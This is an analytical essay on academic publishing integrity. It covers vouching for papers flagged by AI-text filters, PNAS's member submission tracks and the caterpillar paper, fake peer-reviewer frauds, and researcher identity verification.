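The flagged group starts with four bad papers for every sound one, so most of the released papers will be sound only if sound papers are more than four times as likely as bad ones to find a voucher. If 70% of sound papers find one, fewer than 17.5% of bad papers can. The table gives the result for the whole server if moderators catch nothing further.

| | Sound papers online | Bad papers online | Share bad |
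|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 32,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Filter, no vouching | 30,400 | 1,600 | 5% |
| Filter, 5% of flagged bad papers find a voucher | 31,520 | 1,920 | 5.7% |
| Filter, 30% of flagged bad papers find a voucher | 31,520 | 3,520 | 10% |

Even with corrupt vouching, the share of bad papers on the server is half what it would be without a filter. Compared with a filter that allows no appeal, the server accepts 1,120 more sound papers and 1,920 more bad ones. Researchers disagree about tradeoffs like this. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey about a different deterrent, publishing rejected papers with their authors' names. About 45% of the 648 respondents preferred to deter very poor submissions even at the risk of losing some legitimate ones, and 38% preferred the reverse.

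Most of the released papers can also be sound when the filter works badly. Suppose the filter catches only 20% of the bad papers, roughly the share that Pangram caught among rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. It then flags 1,600 bad papers and 1,600 sound ones. If established authors vouch for 5% of the flagged bad papers, 93% of the released papers are sound. But 6,400 bad papers have gone online without a flag, and 17% of the papers on the server are bad.

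### When a vouch is worth selling

The example turns on how many authors of bad papers can find a voucher, and some of them will offer money. For a voucher who cares only about personal gain, selling pays if

price > chance of detection × stake.

The chance of detection is the probability that somebody recognises the paper as bad, traces the vouch and punishes the voucher. If that probability is 5% and the punishment would cost the voucher the equivalent of $10,000, the expected loss is $500, so an offer of $600 would be worth taking.

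Selling vouches in bulk lowers the break-even price of each one, because a voucher can lose the same stake only once. Someone who quickly sells 20 vouches, each with a 5% chance of detection, has a 64% chance that at least one is detected. The expected loss is about $6,400, or $320 per vouch. If the venue allowed only two vouches a year, the expected loss per vouch would be about $490. A limit on vouches per person would therefore raise the break-even price as well as restrict the damage one seller can do.

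Buyers can look for the people with the least to lose, such as someone about to leave research, so the condition has to hold for them as well as for a typical professor. Prices in the existing market for authorship and acceptance suggest what buyers might offer, but the stake and the chance of detection depend on the venue. A conference sends released papers to reviewers, who may well notice that one is worthless. A moderator at a preprint server may spend only a minute on each paper, so the chance of detection could be tiny unless the server also checks a random sample of the vouched papers. In the example, auditing a tenth of the 1,440 released papers would mean reading 144.

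Honest vouchers earn nothing and can still be wrong, so a larger stake also discourages them. Suppose again that a voucher has a 5% chance of losing a $10,000 stake if the paper is bad. If the voucher thinks a colleague's paper has a 5% chance of being bad, the expected loss is $25, which many people would accept as a favour. A stranger's flagged paper has an 80% chance of being bad before the voucher has read anything, so the expected loss is $400. The sensible response is to read the paper carefully or ignore the email, and most busy people will ignore the email. The larger the stake, the more the scheme therefore favours authors whom the vouchers already know.

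Punishing a group is one way to deter people who have little to lose individually. Third Bit's *A Modest Proposal* suggests that when someone submits a paper or review containing AI slop that materially affects the results, the publisher should refuse new submissions from that person's whole department for twelve months. The model is microlending, where small groups of borrowers are responsible for one another's debts and so monitor one another. A department could likewise monitor members who vouch for papers, and it could still be punished after a member who sold vouches had left. Third Bit accepts that innocent people would be punished for someone else's misdeeds. Colleagues who found a bad paper would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

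### Co-authors who act as vouchers

Some conferences already require an established co-author, which is something like a vouch. ICLR 2027 will allow each author at most one submission that has no author qualified to review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no qualified author. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

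That difference is real, but it makes an established co-author a weak signal. Suppose ICLR accepted 30% of the papers that had a qualified author. It would then have accepted about 11% of the others. Among accepted papers, 91% would have had a qualified author, compared with 76% of rejected ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, compared with 14 in the hopeful version of the example. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of soundness, and a deliberate vouch for a flagged paper might carry more information than a name on an author list, but it would have to carry far more to approach a ratio of 14.

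ICLR acknowledges that its rule gives qualified people an incentive to peddle "gift authorships" on work they didn't contribute to. It has limited everyone to 20 papers, partly to stop people from using co-authors to get round the rule on a large scale. It also asks anyone who hears of such deals to report them.

Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, calculated how strong the incentive is to add a qualified co-author. An author without the required publication record can submit one paper alone, but adding a qualified co-author raises the limit to 20. If the author has 20 papers ready, adding the co-author is worthwhile unless the author loses at least 95% of the credit for each paper, since 20 papers at 5% of the credit equal one paper at full credit. Few people have 20 real papers ready, but someone who generates them by machine might. With five papers, the threshold is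 80%.

Tighter requirements don't help. Xing and Brian applied the rule to the previous year's 19,814 submissions and found 5,558 teams that would gain from recruiting a qualified co-author. If only an earlier ICLR paper counted as a qualification, the number of such teams would rise to 12,068. The same would probably happen with vouching for flagged papers, because a stricter definition of "established" leaves fewer people able to vouch and more people who need them, which raises the price of a vouch.

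AISTATS, another machine-learning conference, applies its limit to each author instead. At its 2027 conference, authors with no paper at any of four leading venues may appear on at most three submissions, whoever their co-authors are, while others may appear on up to 12. A newcomer could get around the limit by leaving their own name off a paper. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that without penalties for poor submissions, caps may mostly change who is listed on a paper, not whether it is submitted.

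Vouching for a flagged paper has one advantage over these rules, because a voucher doesn't need to become an author. An honest senior researcher can help a stranger without taking undeserved credit, while a dishonest one would need cash or a favour in return instead of an extra publication.

### Vouchers' time and strangers' papers

Shan and colleagues object that screening merely moves the work from reviewers to the chairs who must sort through the flagged papers. Vouching moves that work to the wider community and may increase it. If moderators spent ten minutes on each of the 8,000 flagged papers in the example, they would need about 1,300 hours. If each author instead asked three people to vouch, and each spent ten minutes on the paper, the total would be 4,000 hours.

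Supporters reply that a supervisor or close colleague has often read the paper already, so vouching takes a minute. That is true of many sound papers, but most flagged papers are bad, and their authors have the most reason to keep asking. A venue could reduce the load on established authors by forwarding requests itself, one at a time, and limiting each paper to two or three. It would then also see who was asking one person after another, which arXiv can see only if endorsers record their refusals.

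Authors without contacts would fare worse than the 70% average suggests. Suppose five in seven of the flagged sound papers come from well-connected authors, and 90% of those papers find a voucher, compared with 20% of the rest. The average is still 70%, but about 366 of the 480 sound papers that stay out come from the unconnected authors, who wrote only 457 of the 1,600. Shan and colleagues add that quick screening particularly disadvantages non-native English speakers, many of whom use AI for translation or polishing. Some of the authors most likely to need a voucher may therefore be among those with the fewest senior contacts.

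If the alternative is a filter with no appeal, all 1,600 sound papers would stay out without vouching, so even unconnected authors gain a little from it. But if the alternative is a moderator who reads flagged papers, vouching can make things worse for those left behind. Before anyone vouches, one flagged paper in five is sound. Afterwards, in the version with a ratio of 14, 480 sound papers remain among 6,560, or about one in 14. A moderator with a few spare hours would find far fewer good papers there and might reasonably stop looking. A venue could guard against this by reserving some moderators' time for flagged papers by authors who have nobody to ask, before it opens the rest to vouching.

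### Authors who learn what the filter flags

Filters also become less useful as people learn how they work. Shan and colleagues argue that any fixed screening step gives attackers a target, and they cite a rewriting method that reduced detection rates by over 98%. But when Saha and colleagues used paraphrasing software to disguise fully AI-generated reviews, the detector Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them as AI or mixed. The two results involve different detectors and methods, but together they suggest that evasion is possible and not always easy.

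It is less clear how often authors do this in practice. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records. It found good evidence that people can manipulate automated evaluation, but much less direct evidence of how authors adapt after a venue changes its rules. Some venues make adaptation easy. On the EA Forum, a writer can save a draft and see a few seconds later which label Pangram would give it. This helps honest writers avoid a surprise, but it also lets anyone else keep editing until the label disappears.

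Vouching does nothing about papers that get past the filter, because their authors never need a voucher. If determined cheats learn to avoid flags, the people still asking for vouches will increasingly be honest authors who used AI openly and careless ones who didn't know how to hide it. The papers released through vouching would look better and better while bad papers accumulated on the server. Moderators could detect this by reading a random sample of the papers the filter had passed. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about 10 bad papers if the filter caught 80% of them, and about 35 if it caught only 20%.

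## Papers communicated and contributed by academy members at PNAS

In the proposals for flagged papers, a vouch only gets a paper back into the queue, and somebody else judges it. People who vouched for papers at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) long had much more power, because they also chose the referees. The journal dates from 1914 and belongs to the US National Academy of Sciences, an honorary society that elects members for their research. For much of its history, it published only papers that members had written or put forward for somebody else.

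### Three ways in

In 1995 the editor-in-chief, Nicholas Cozzarelli, began a trial of direct submission, which let outsiders submit papers without a member's sponsorship, according to PNAS's *Author FAQ*. Jiang (1998) dates the full three-track system to January 1996. Members could "communicate" an outsider's paper or "contribute" their own, and everyone else submitted directly.

PNAS's *Information for Authors* (2009) allowed each member to communicate two papers a year, within the member's area of expertise, and to contribute four. For both kinds of paper, the member picked at least two referees, collected their reports and sent everything to the journal with a short statement endorsing publication. Referees had to come from outside the authors' institutions, and members were supposed to exclude anyone who had published with the authors in the past 48 months. The journal's Editorial Board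 made the final decision.

Each published paper named the member who had communicated or contributed it, so readers could see who had vouched for a bad paper, whereas at arXiv only administrators see an endorser's vote. PNAS also barred authors from taking a paper to another member after one had rejected it, although a member who declined by email would probably have left no record.

The board rarely overruled a member. Schekman (2008), who had succeeded Cozzarelli as editor-in-chief, told members in a letter that about 800 communicated and 800 contributed papers had come in the year before. The board had rejected 32 of the communicated papers (4%) and 15 of the contributed papers (2%). By contrast, it rejected most direct submissions before peer review. This comparison makes the member tracks look more lenient than they were, because a member could drop a paper after bad reviews without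 it being counted.

In the same letter, Schekman weakened one of the board's checks. When the board doubted a member's choice of referees, it had been able to consult other experts without telling the member who they were. After some members objected, Schekman promised that the board would consult new referees only with the member's approval.

### The caterpillar paper

In August 2009 PNAS published online a paper by Donald Williamson, a retired biologist at the University of Liverpool, on the origin of caterpillars. Williamson argued that the ancestors of butterflies had cross-bred with velvet worms, soft-bodied animals that look like caterpillars, and that this gave rise to metamorphosis. Times Higher Education reported in *“Bigwig” ushered “nonsense” paper into top journal, say scientists* that seven journals had already rejected the paper. Lynn Margulis, an academy member at the University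 of Massachusetts Amherst, communicated it to PNAS. Williamson described Margulis as a "good friend" who had long supported the hypothesis.

Margulis told a reporter that it took "6 or 7" reviews to get the "2 or 3" positive ones she needed, according to Scientific American's *Controversial caterpillar-evolution study formally rebutted*. Schekman responded that members must submit every review they receive, including unfavourable ones, according to The Scientist.

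Without this rule, a member can shop around for favorable reviews, much as an arXiv newcomer can for endorsers. Suppose each referee has a 25% chance of approving a bad paper and a 75% chance of approving a good one. If a member asks two referees and both must approve, 6% of bad papers and 56% of good ones pass, so a good paper is nine times as likely to pass. If the member asks seven and submits only the two best reviews, 56% of bad papers and nearly all good ones pass, so a good paper is only 1.8 times as likely to pass. This can happen even if every review is honest, because the board sees only the two that were submitted.

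Times Higher Education's *Probe leaves butterfly paper's fate up in the air* describes how PNAS put print publication on hold while it looked into what Margulis had passed on to the journal. Schekman wrote to Margulis to demand an explanation. Margulis replied that three researchers had declined because they lacked time or expertise, and that she had left out two others because they lacked formal credentials. This is more innocent than discarding bad reviews, but even on her account the board apparently hadn't received everything.

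That autumn PNAS published a rebuttal by the biologists Michael Hart and Richard Grosberg. Williamson's hypothesis implied that insects with caterpillars should have larger genomes than velvet worms, because they would carry genes from both lines. Hart and Grosberg pointed out that one velvet worm has a larger genome than almost any known insect, and that every available test of the animals' family tree counted against the hypothesis. The journal eventually printed Williamson's paper and the rebuttal in the same issue. Williamson kept defending the idea, for instance in *Reply to Giribet* (2009), a published response to another critic.

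Because the claim was sensational, readers corrected the mistake within months in the journal that published it. A dull paper with the same weaknesses would probably have attracted no rebuttal.

### The case for letting members decide

Margulis had some reason to distrust referees. She was known for the theory that parts of complex cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and the blog Omics! Omics! (2009) describes how that theory struggled before it reached the textbooks. The blogger argues that crazy hypotheses need an outlet because they are sometimes right, but that a blog is enough. That seems right, since Williamson didn't need PNAS to make the idea public. Margulis's vouch added the journal's prestige.

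In *Worst paper of the year* (2009), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne complained that members could use reviews from friends or known sympathisers. He gave the chemist Linus Pauling's papers on vitamin C as the most famous earlier example of bad work in PNAS.

Individual blunders can't show whether the tracks did more harm than good. *Systematic Differences in Impact across Publication Tracks at PNAS* (Rand and Pfeiffer, 2009) compares 2,695 papers that the journal published between June 2004 and April 2005, using citations counted in October 2006 and again in May 2009. The table gives the later count.

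| Track | Median citations | Range in the least-cited tenth | Range in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32.5 | 0–11 | 81–403 |
| Communicated | 31 | 0–11 | 87–313 |
| Contributed | 28 | 0–9 | 87–975 |

After adjusting for topic, publication date, open access and special features, Rand and Pfeiffer found that contributed papers received about 10% fewer citations than direct submissions. Among the least-cited tenth of each track, contributed papers received about 30% fewer. Among the most-cited tenth, they received more citations than direct submissions. Rand and Pfeiffer summarize this advantage as about 10%, though their coefficient for 2009 implies closer to 18%. Communicated papers were cited about as often as direct submissions on average, and more often among the most-cited papers.

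Contributed papers were therefore riskier, with more failures and more major successes. Rand and Pfeiffer suggest that the member tracks may have helped groundbreaking or urgent work that would have suffered in ordinary review, and that a journal could reasonably accept some weak papers in exchange. This tradeoff may suit a journal that aims to publish famous papers, but it is less suitable for a preprint server that mainly aims to keep bad papers out.

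### What citations can't show

Every contributed paper has an academy member among its authors, and well-known names attract readers. If members' papers tend to collect extra citations regardless of quality, the 10% shortfall in citations understates the difference in quality, and fame may partly explain the most-cited contributed papers. Members also choose the track for each paper, and Rand and Pfeiffer note that they might use the easier one for weak papers, for strong papers they want published quickly, or for both. The comparison also covers only published papers, so it mixes the effect of vouching with the effect of the journal's much stricter selection of direct submissions.

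An average can also hide a minority of bad papers. Rand and Pfeiffer found no significant difference in citations between communicated papers and direct submissions, but their margin of error runs from about 10% fewer for communicated papers to about 4% more. If one communicated paper in ten had received half the usual number of citations, the average would still fall within that range.

Citations also measure attention better than soundness. Hart and Grosberg's rebuttal of Williamson's paper, for example, adds to that paper's citation count. A much better test of vouching would be to have independent experts re-review a random sample of papers from each track, without knowing which track each paper came from.

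Phil Davis, a publishing consultant whom PNAS had hired to study the tracks, extended the comparison to papers from 1997 to 2014 and described the results on The Scholarly Kitchen (2016). Over the whole period, contributed papers received 9% fewer citations, but the gap narrowed from 13.6% in 2005 to 2.2% in 2014. Davis thinks tighter editorial policy is the likely cause, but acknowledges that some members may avoid the contributed track because its label on the first page carries a stigma. If members moved their papers between tracks, the gap could have narrowed without any change in how carefully referees read them.

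The track's advantage among the most highly cited papers also faded. Over the last five years of the study, Davis could not detect an excess of either highly cited or uncited papers. Tighter rules may have deprived the journal of some of the exceptional papers that had justified the track, or the earlier advantage may have come from something other than the track.

The microbiology journal *mBio* ran a similar track for members of the American Academy of Microbiology, who could submit one paper a year with reviews they had solicited themselves. Reviewers had to attest that the paper was in the top 10% of its field. The editorial *The mBio American Academy of Microbiology Submission Track in 2017* (Casadevall and Shenk, 2017) reports that these papers received as many citations as regular ones and that the journal had no evidence of abuse.

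### How PNAS narrowed the tracks

From January 2009, PNAS required members who disclosed a significant conflict of interest to submit directly, because board members worried that such conflicts were more dangerous when authors chose their own referees.

In September 2009, a few weeks after the caterpillar paper appeared, PNAS announced that it would end the communicated track on 1 July 2010. The journal denied any connection, explaining that direct submission had worked so well that outsiders no longer needed a sponsor. The numbers give this some support. *PNAS scraps special submission* (Grant, 2009) reports that about 390 communicated papers had appeared so far that year, 12.5% of the total. That is a pace of under 600 a year, compared with nearly 770 that the board had approved in 2007. The track was shrinking, but it was still far from disappearing on its own.

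Sponsorship survived for a while in a milder form. Authors who submitted directly could name a "prearranged editor", a member who had agreed to oversee the review. Harvard University's *Do You Have a Paper to Submit to PNAS?* describes this as an option only for certain kinds of paper, such as those in areas with few academy members. The journal's staff, rather than the member, contacted the referees for these papers.

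Members kept the right to contribute their own papers, and in 2014 the journalist Peter Aldhous examined in *Nature* who was using it. According to EASE's summary, *Publication in PNAS* (2014), only a few members had used the full allowance of four papers a year, and most averaged fewer than one. Aldhous also found that direct submissions were much less likely to be accepted than contributed papers, and concluded that the journal seemed to be making progress against abuse.

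Since January 2017 the journal's office has handled the review of contributed papers, so members no longer collect the reports themselves. The limit has also fallen to two papers a year. PNAS's *Editorial & Journal Policies*, as they stood in 2020, require the member to have helped directly to design and carry out at least a significant part of the work. The member still proposes at least two reviewers who have agreed to take part, but PNAS prints their names with the paper. An editor who agrees with a single negative review can recommend rejection. The track still exists in 2026, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Proceedings (PNAS)* page for members, and a submission guide by Manusights gives the same limit of two.

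Together these changes close the gap that the caterpillar paper exposed, because a member can no longer withhold a review that PNAS itself requested. A member can still privately ask colleagues for their opinions and nominate the two who seem most enthusiastic. Printing the reviewers' names puts their reputations at stake, but it may also make them reluctant to criticise an eminent colleague in public.

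### Vouchers with real names and high standing

This case involved no fake accounts, and an identity check on Margulis or Williamson would have found nothing wrong. The academy had about 2,800 members in 2019, each elected under their own name, and nobody could escape a bad record by rejoining as someone else.

There is also no sign of any payment. Margulis seems to have believed in the paper, and a stake does little to deter sincere vouchers, who see little risk because they expect the paper to be proved right. Her standing didn't help either, since she was a cell biologist vouching for a claim about insect evolution. Williamson's idea of two lineages merging also resembled her own successful theory, which may have made it look more plausible to her than to other biologists.

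The system was weak because the member who vouched for a paper also controlled the reviews meant to check that judgment. A paper mill gains the same control when it pays an editor or plants one. PNAS's most useful reform was to take over the reviewing, which works against both favoritism and bribery.

The cap on contributed papers limits only the few members who use the track heavily. If all 2,800 members contributed two papers a year, they would submit 5,600. In 2018 the journal published about 3,200 papers, of which just over 800 were contributed. The track stays small mainly because most members rarely use it. An academy that elects its members can perhaps rely on them to hold back, but arXiv can't expect the same from everyone with a few recent papers.

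## Invented and stolen reviewer identities

At PNAS, an academy member chose the referees, and readers could see who that member was. Many other journals ask authors to suggest reviewers, which is reasonable because an author in a narrow speciality may know better than the editor who can judge the work. For years, editors often sent the request to whatever email address the author gave and treated whoever answered as the reviewer. An author who supplied a false address could therefore review their own paper.

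STM, the international trade association of academic publishers, calls this an open trust model, in which journals often ask only for a working email address. Authors can abuse it by inventing a reviewer, but an editor who looks for that person's papers will find none. They can also attach a false email address to a real researcher's name. This passes the same check because the researcher has the right publications.

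*Scholarly Publishing, Boundary Processes, and the Problem of Fake Peer Reviews* describes an early case of a stolen reviewer identity, which an editor brought to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a body that advises journals on misconduct. The editor noticed that one reviewer suggested by the submitting author used a different email address elsewhere, and sent requests to both the reviewers' institutional addresses and the addresses the author had given. The real reviewer declined, while the impostor returned a review within hours.

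### Hyung-In Moon and the one-day reviews

In 2010 Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean researcher who studied plant compounds, submitted a manuscript to the *Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry* with a list of suggested reviewers. Good reviews came back in a day or two, which made the editor, Claudiu Supuran, suspicious. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Fake peer reviews, the latest form of scientific fraud, fool journals*, Supuran then sent the paper to two scientists of his own choosing. Their reviews were also positive, so the journal published it.

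Moon kept submitting papers, and the next year Supuran checked the reviewers more closely. Some supposedly worked at the University of Florida but used Gmail or Yahoo addresses, and Supuran's contacts at the university had never heard of them. When Supuran insisted on speaking to the reviewers, Moon admitted they did not exist. Supuran says Moon also admitted falsifying data.

The publisher, Informa Healthcare, found that Moon had used several methods, according to the Retraction Watch post *Korean plant compound researcher faked email addresses* (2012). Some reviewers were Moon or colleagues under false names, some were real scientists in whose names Moon had opened email accounts, and some were invented. The reviews nearly always recommended publication but also suggested improvements, as genuine reviews do. Moon told Retraction Watch that he had only suggested friends and colleagues, and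 that the editors had failed to confirm who the reviewers were. Informa acknowledged in its retraction notice that it should have verified the reviews more rigorously.

The first retractions appeared in August 2012, about two years after Supuran first became suspicious. Moon's total later reached 35, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction count grows to 35 for scientist who faked emails*. Seven of these were older and concerned experimental errors or unreliable data, which leaves 28 for the false reviews.

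Informa told its editors to get at least one review from somebody the author had not suggested, and Supuran's journal began to require two such reviews. In the PNAS example, a genuine referee approves a bad paper 25% of the time and both referees must approve. On those numbers, a bad paper always passes with two false reviewers, passes 25% of the time with one false and one genuine reviewer, and passes about 6% of the time with two genuine ones. But even the stricter rule only restores ordinary peer review, and two reviewers Supuran chose himself had approved Moon's paper in 2010.

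Elsevier, another large publisher, already told its editors to take reviewers' addresses from its own database instead of from the author. This is sound, but it makes the database a target. Elsevier retracted 11 papers in 2012 after somebody broke into its reviewing system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A fraud accusation like nothing you've seen before* (2014). At least one review carried the name of an established scientist who knew nothing about it. The researchers who wrote the papers were apparently innocent.

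### The ring at the *Journal of Vibration and Control*

In July 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from a journal on vibration and acoustics. According to SAGE's statement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Academic Journals* (2014), the publisher strongly suspected Peter Chen, who had worked at National Pingtung University of Education in Taiwan, of being at the centre of the fraud. SAGE found that Chen had opened several accounts in its submission system with different email addresses, and had used one to review his own paper at least once.

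SAGE and the journal's editor-in-chief, Ali Nayfeh, learned of a possible ring in 2013, though the statement does not mention what first alerted them. Chen's duplicate accounts led SAGE to examine the co-authors and reviewers of Chen's papers, and their names appeared to form a ring. Because a fake reviewer is created to favour somebody, investigators can trace one exposed account to the papers it helped, and those papers to other accounts. The investigation still took 14 months.

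SAGE alleged that Chen and possible collaborators had set up as many as 130 fake email accounts, the Los Angeles Times reported. SAGE retracted 60 papers, but not all of them necessarily had authors who cheated, because it withdrew every paper with at least one implicated author or reviewer. Taiwan's education minister, Chiang Wei-ling, whose name was on five of the papers, resigned, according to the South China Morning Post.

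*SAGE investigation wises up to signs of rigged review* (2014) reports that SAGE appointed three senior editors and 27 associate editors to make the journal less vulnerable. More editors should help, because checking a reviewer takes time that editors often lack. At Supuran's journal, four editors shared 500 to 600 papers a year.

In August 2015 SAGE retracted 17 more papers, from five journals, over reviews done before its new checks, according to Retraction Watch's *17 retractions from SAGE journals* (2015). Another SAGE journal retracted six papers in late 2016 and 2017. These retractions are more worrying because the papers were all submitted after the 2014 scandal, as Retraction Watch (2017) reports. In one case, somebody had fabricated contact details for real people. SAGE learned of the problem from an anonymous tip.

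### Agencies that supplied the reviewers

Moon and Chen were helping their own papers. In November 2014 BioMed Central, which publishes open-access journals in biology and medicine, found that outside companies might be doing the same for paying clients. Vence's *Peer Review Manipulation?* reports that editors investigated after final checks on some manuscripts turned up misspelled reviewer names and mismatched email addresses.

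BioMed Central searched all its journals and found 43 published articles with reviews from fabricated reviewers (*Inappropriate manipulation of peer review*, 2015). It also wrote to institutions about a much larger number of rejected articles for which someone had suggested fabricated reviewers. So the trick failed far more often than it worked, perhaps because editors also consulted other referees or rejected the papers themselves.

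Some of the suspects were agencies that edit authors' English and help them submit. Authors gave BioMed Central the names of agencies that guarantee favourable reviews for a fee. COPE described agencies that gave journals fabricated contact details for reviewers during submission, then sent in reviews from those addresses. An author who paid for language editing might not know about this. If the journal finds out, it rejects or retracts the author's paper, but the agency can keep working for other clients.

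Springer retracted 64 articles from ten journals in August 2015, after editorial checks found fake email addresses. It too suspected agencies, and it encouraged authors to resubmit for genuine review if their institutions had cleared them. Retraction Watch's *64 more papers retracted for fake reviews, this time from Springer journals* (2015) put the total number of retractions for fake reviews, across all publishers, above 230, about 15% of the retractions it knew of since 2012. Two days later, 17 retractions by SAGE brought the count to 250.

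BioMed Central tightened its rules by removing the form in which authors suggested reviewers, although editors could still invite suggestions in a cover letter, with an institutional address or other information to verify them. Springer announced closer checks and allowed its journals to ask for a suggested reviewer's institutional address or number in Scopus, a database of publications. Neither change would stop a dishonest editor, and Retraction Watch had learned a month earlier that editors at journals published by Hindawi had faked reviewers' emails for more than 30 papers.

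Fake reviewers continued to appear after 2015. In *Retraction* (2024), the publisher Frontiers confirmed that fake reviewers had assessed a paper on detecting brain tumours. The paper's authors did not agree to the retraction. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* reports that compromised peer review was the most common reason for retracting papers on AI, but this category includes misconduct by editors as well as false identities.

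Most known frauds were caught because the fraudster was hasty or careless, for example by returning a review within hours or misspelling a name. The number of retractions is therefore a poor guide to how many careful frauds succeeded.

### Real researchers' names at AI conferences

AI conferences have to match thousands of reviewers with papers in a few days, and many recruit through open online forms. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes how dishonest researchers used these forms to sign up as somebody else, entering a real researcher's name, employer and publications but an email address they controlled. Where a conference recruited from profiles on a reviewing website instead, they created a false profile there.

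The organisers then checked whether the applicant was experienced enough to review. The impostor passed because the record was genuine, though it belonged to someone else. Once accepted, the impostor tried to get assigned to their own paper, for example by bidding for it, and gave it a favourable review.

Staff at OpenReview investigated several conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. They found 94 false profiles of reviewers and meta-reviewers (people who supervise the reviewing of a paper). Some researchers had created several each to improve their chances. Shah and colleagues do not disclose how the profiles were detected, perhaps to avoid helping future impostors.

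The 94 impostors would be less than half a percent of a pool of 20,000 reviewers, but they are only the ones staff caught, and an impostor needs to reach only one particular paper to succeed. Many conferences also import their reviewer lists from earlier years, so an undetected impostor may be invited back repeatedly.

All 94 profiles had an email address verified through a link from OpenReview. Of these addresses, 92 belonged to reputable universities and two to institutions that no longer exist. In many cases the impostor or a helper had a university account and added an alias (an additional address) that resembled the name of someone else there. Checking that the address matched the claimed employer therefore did not expose these impostors.

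Institutional addresses can still be useful as a check. They speed up the approval of new profiles, so impostors have good reason to get one. Some who couldn't may have given up, and they would not appear among the 94.

Shah and colleagues recommend several defences, some of which OpenReview already uses. The main one is to confirm that the reviewer wrote the listed papers, for example by checking that the papers and the review came from the same account. They also recommend that platforms look closely at profiles created just before a deadline and remove duplicates, and that universities detect when somebody creates an email alias in another person's name and let outsiders verify who owns an address.

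For reviewers with no publications on the platform, Shah and colleagues suggest having others vouch for them, provided that the consequences of misconduct spread through the network of people who vouch. They cite arXiv's endorsements as a precedent, although arXiv's rules allow misconduct to be traced back to endorsers but don't require it.

### What an institutional address or login proves

Anyone can open a free email account under almost any name. A university address is harder for an impostor to get, because somebody there has to provide it or fail to notice it. Lloyd (2026), in *Moving from identifier to identity for researchers*, reports that most editorial platforms still accept personal addresses as proof of identity. Lloyd runs a company that sells identity services and gains if publishers buy more of them, but the cases above support the complaint.

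Requiring an institutional address would exclude independent researchers and inconvenience people who keep one personal address as they move between jobs. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers had no institutional address, and that nobody has drawn up a clear list of trustworthy domains. If 5% of a pool of 20,000 had no institutional address, the rule would turn away 1,000 honest people without stopping any of the 94 impostors. An institutional address also shows only that somebody has a mailbox, and arXiv no longer accepts that alone for endorsement.

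A login through the university is a stronger check. With federated authentication, a user signs in with a university account, and the university confirms the user's identity to the publisher. Publishers already use it to control access to paid articles, so some of them check readers more carefully than reviewers. It should stop most impostors who rely on an email alias, because a second address does not normally come with a second login. It would not detect a stolen or borrowed account, and it excludes people whose institutions have not joined. Lloyd notes that more and more submissions come from researchers at these institutions.

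### ORCID records

Shah and colleagues point out that ORCID neither verifies personal identities nor prevents duplicates, so an impostor can create a false record in a few minutes. SocArXiv requires the submitting author to link a public ORCID record under the same name as on the paper. Almost anyone can comply, since registration is free, but moderators cannot tell from the link alone whether the name is real. The rule mainly gives them a record to look at, and it means that an author who starts again under a new name has an empty record.

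Entries on a researcher's record are more informative when someone else added them, such as a university confirming that it employs the person. These entries are called trust markers, and an impostor would have to deceive or corrupt an institution to get one. Relying on them disadvantages newcomers and people whose employers don't add them. A marker for a published paper proves only that a journal published it, so a paper mill that gets articles into real journals can build up a convincing record.

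Lloyd suggests looking at publication histories. Fraudulent identities tend to have either no history, because they were just created in bulk, or an implausibly large one, because a paper mill uses each working identity as much as it can. An implausibly large history is the more useful sign, since a first-year doctoral student also has no history.

ORCID can protect better against stolen identities if people have to log in to it. Shah and colleagues propose requiring reviewers to log in and having the platform compare their ORCID number with the one attached to the papers they claim. Somebody who had only copied a researcher's name and publication list would fail this check. It works only where journals and conferences record their authors' ORCID numbers, which would require integrating ORCID more closely with computer science publishing.

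The same check would help with stolen author names. Dominy's *Identity Theft in Academia* describes predatory journals (journals that take fees without proper review) that try to look respectable by listing reputable scientists as authors of papers they did not write. A legitimate journal or preprint server could avoid publishing such papers by asking every listed author to confirm authorship from their own account.

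Vouching for flagged papers would need this protection too. A server that let authors name their voucher and supply the voucher's email address would repeat the mistake that Moon exploited. arXiv avoids this by giving the right to endorse only to accounts with enough recent papers, so an impostor would have to take over an endorser's account.

### STM's framework

An STM working group published a report on identity in October 2024 and a draft Researcher Identity Verification Framework for consultation in March 2025. Under the framework, publishers would first assess how much fraud they face and how confident they need to be about a person's identity, then choose from a range of checks. The framework recommends institutional logins and ORCID trust markers, and insists on alternatives for people who have neither, according to STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research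 integrity in scholarly publishing*. One option is a government document, such as a passport or driving licence, according to The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025).

Requiring a passport makes it much harder to pose as a named person, because an impostor would need a forged or borrowed document in that name. The requirement also excludes people who have no passport or don't want to show it to a publisher. And a passport doesn't prove that its holder wrote a particular set of papers, since several researchers may share a name. Lloyd describes using government documents as still conceptual and in need of testing.

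Offering alternative ways to verify identity is fair to outsiders, but it lets an impostor choose the easiest one. If a reviewer can qualify either by logging in through a university or by having a colleague confirm their identity, the system is only as reliable as the colleague's word. A journal could limit the harm by giving less power to reviewers who were verified by a weaker method. For example, it might accept their reviews but never publish a paper based on those reviews alone.

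Lloyd argues for starting with modest checks mainly on economic grounds. Paper mills rely on cheap, automated identities, so even a small extra cost could make some of them unprofitable. This is plausible for a business that creates accounts in bulk, but less so for the impostors at AI conferences, who needed only one or a few profiles to help their own papers. Someone who has spent months on a paper is unlikely to give up because a fake reviewer takes another hour to set up. Mills can also spread the cost. If they use a $50 verified identity for ten papers, it adds $5 to each, although heavy use makes the identity easier to spot.

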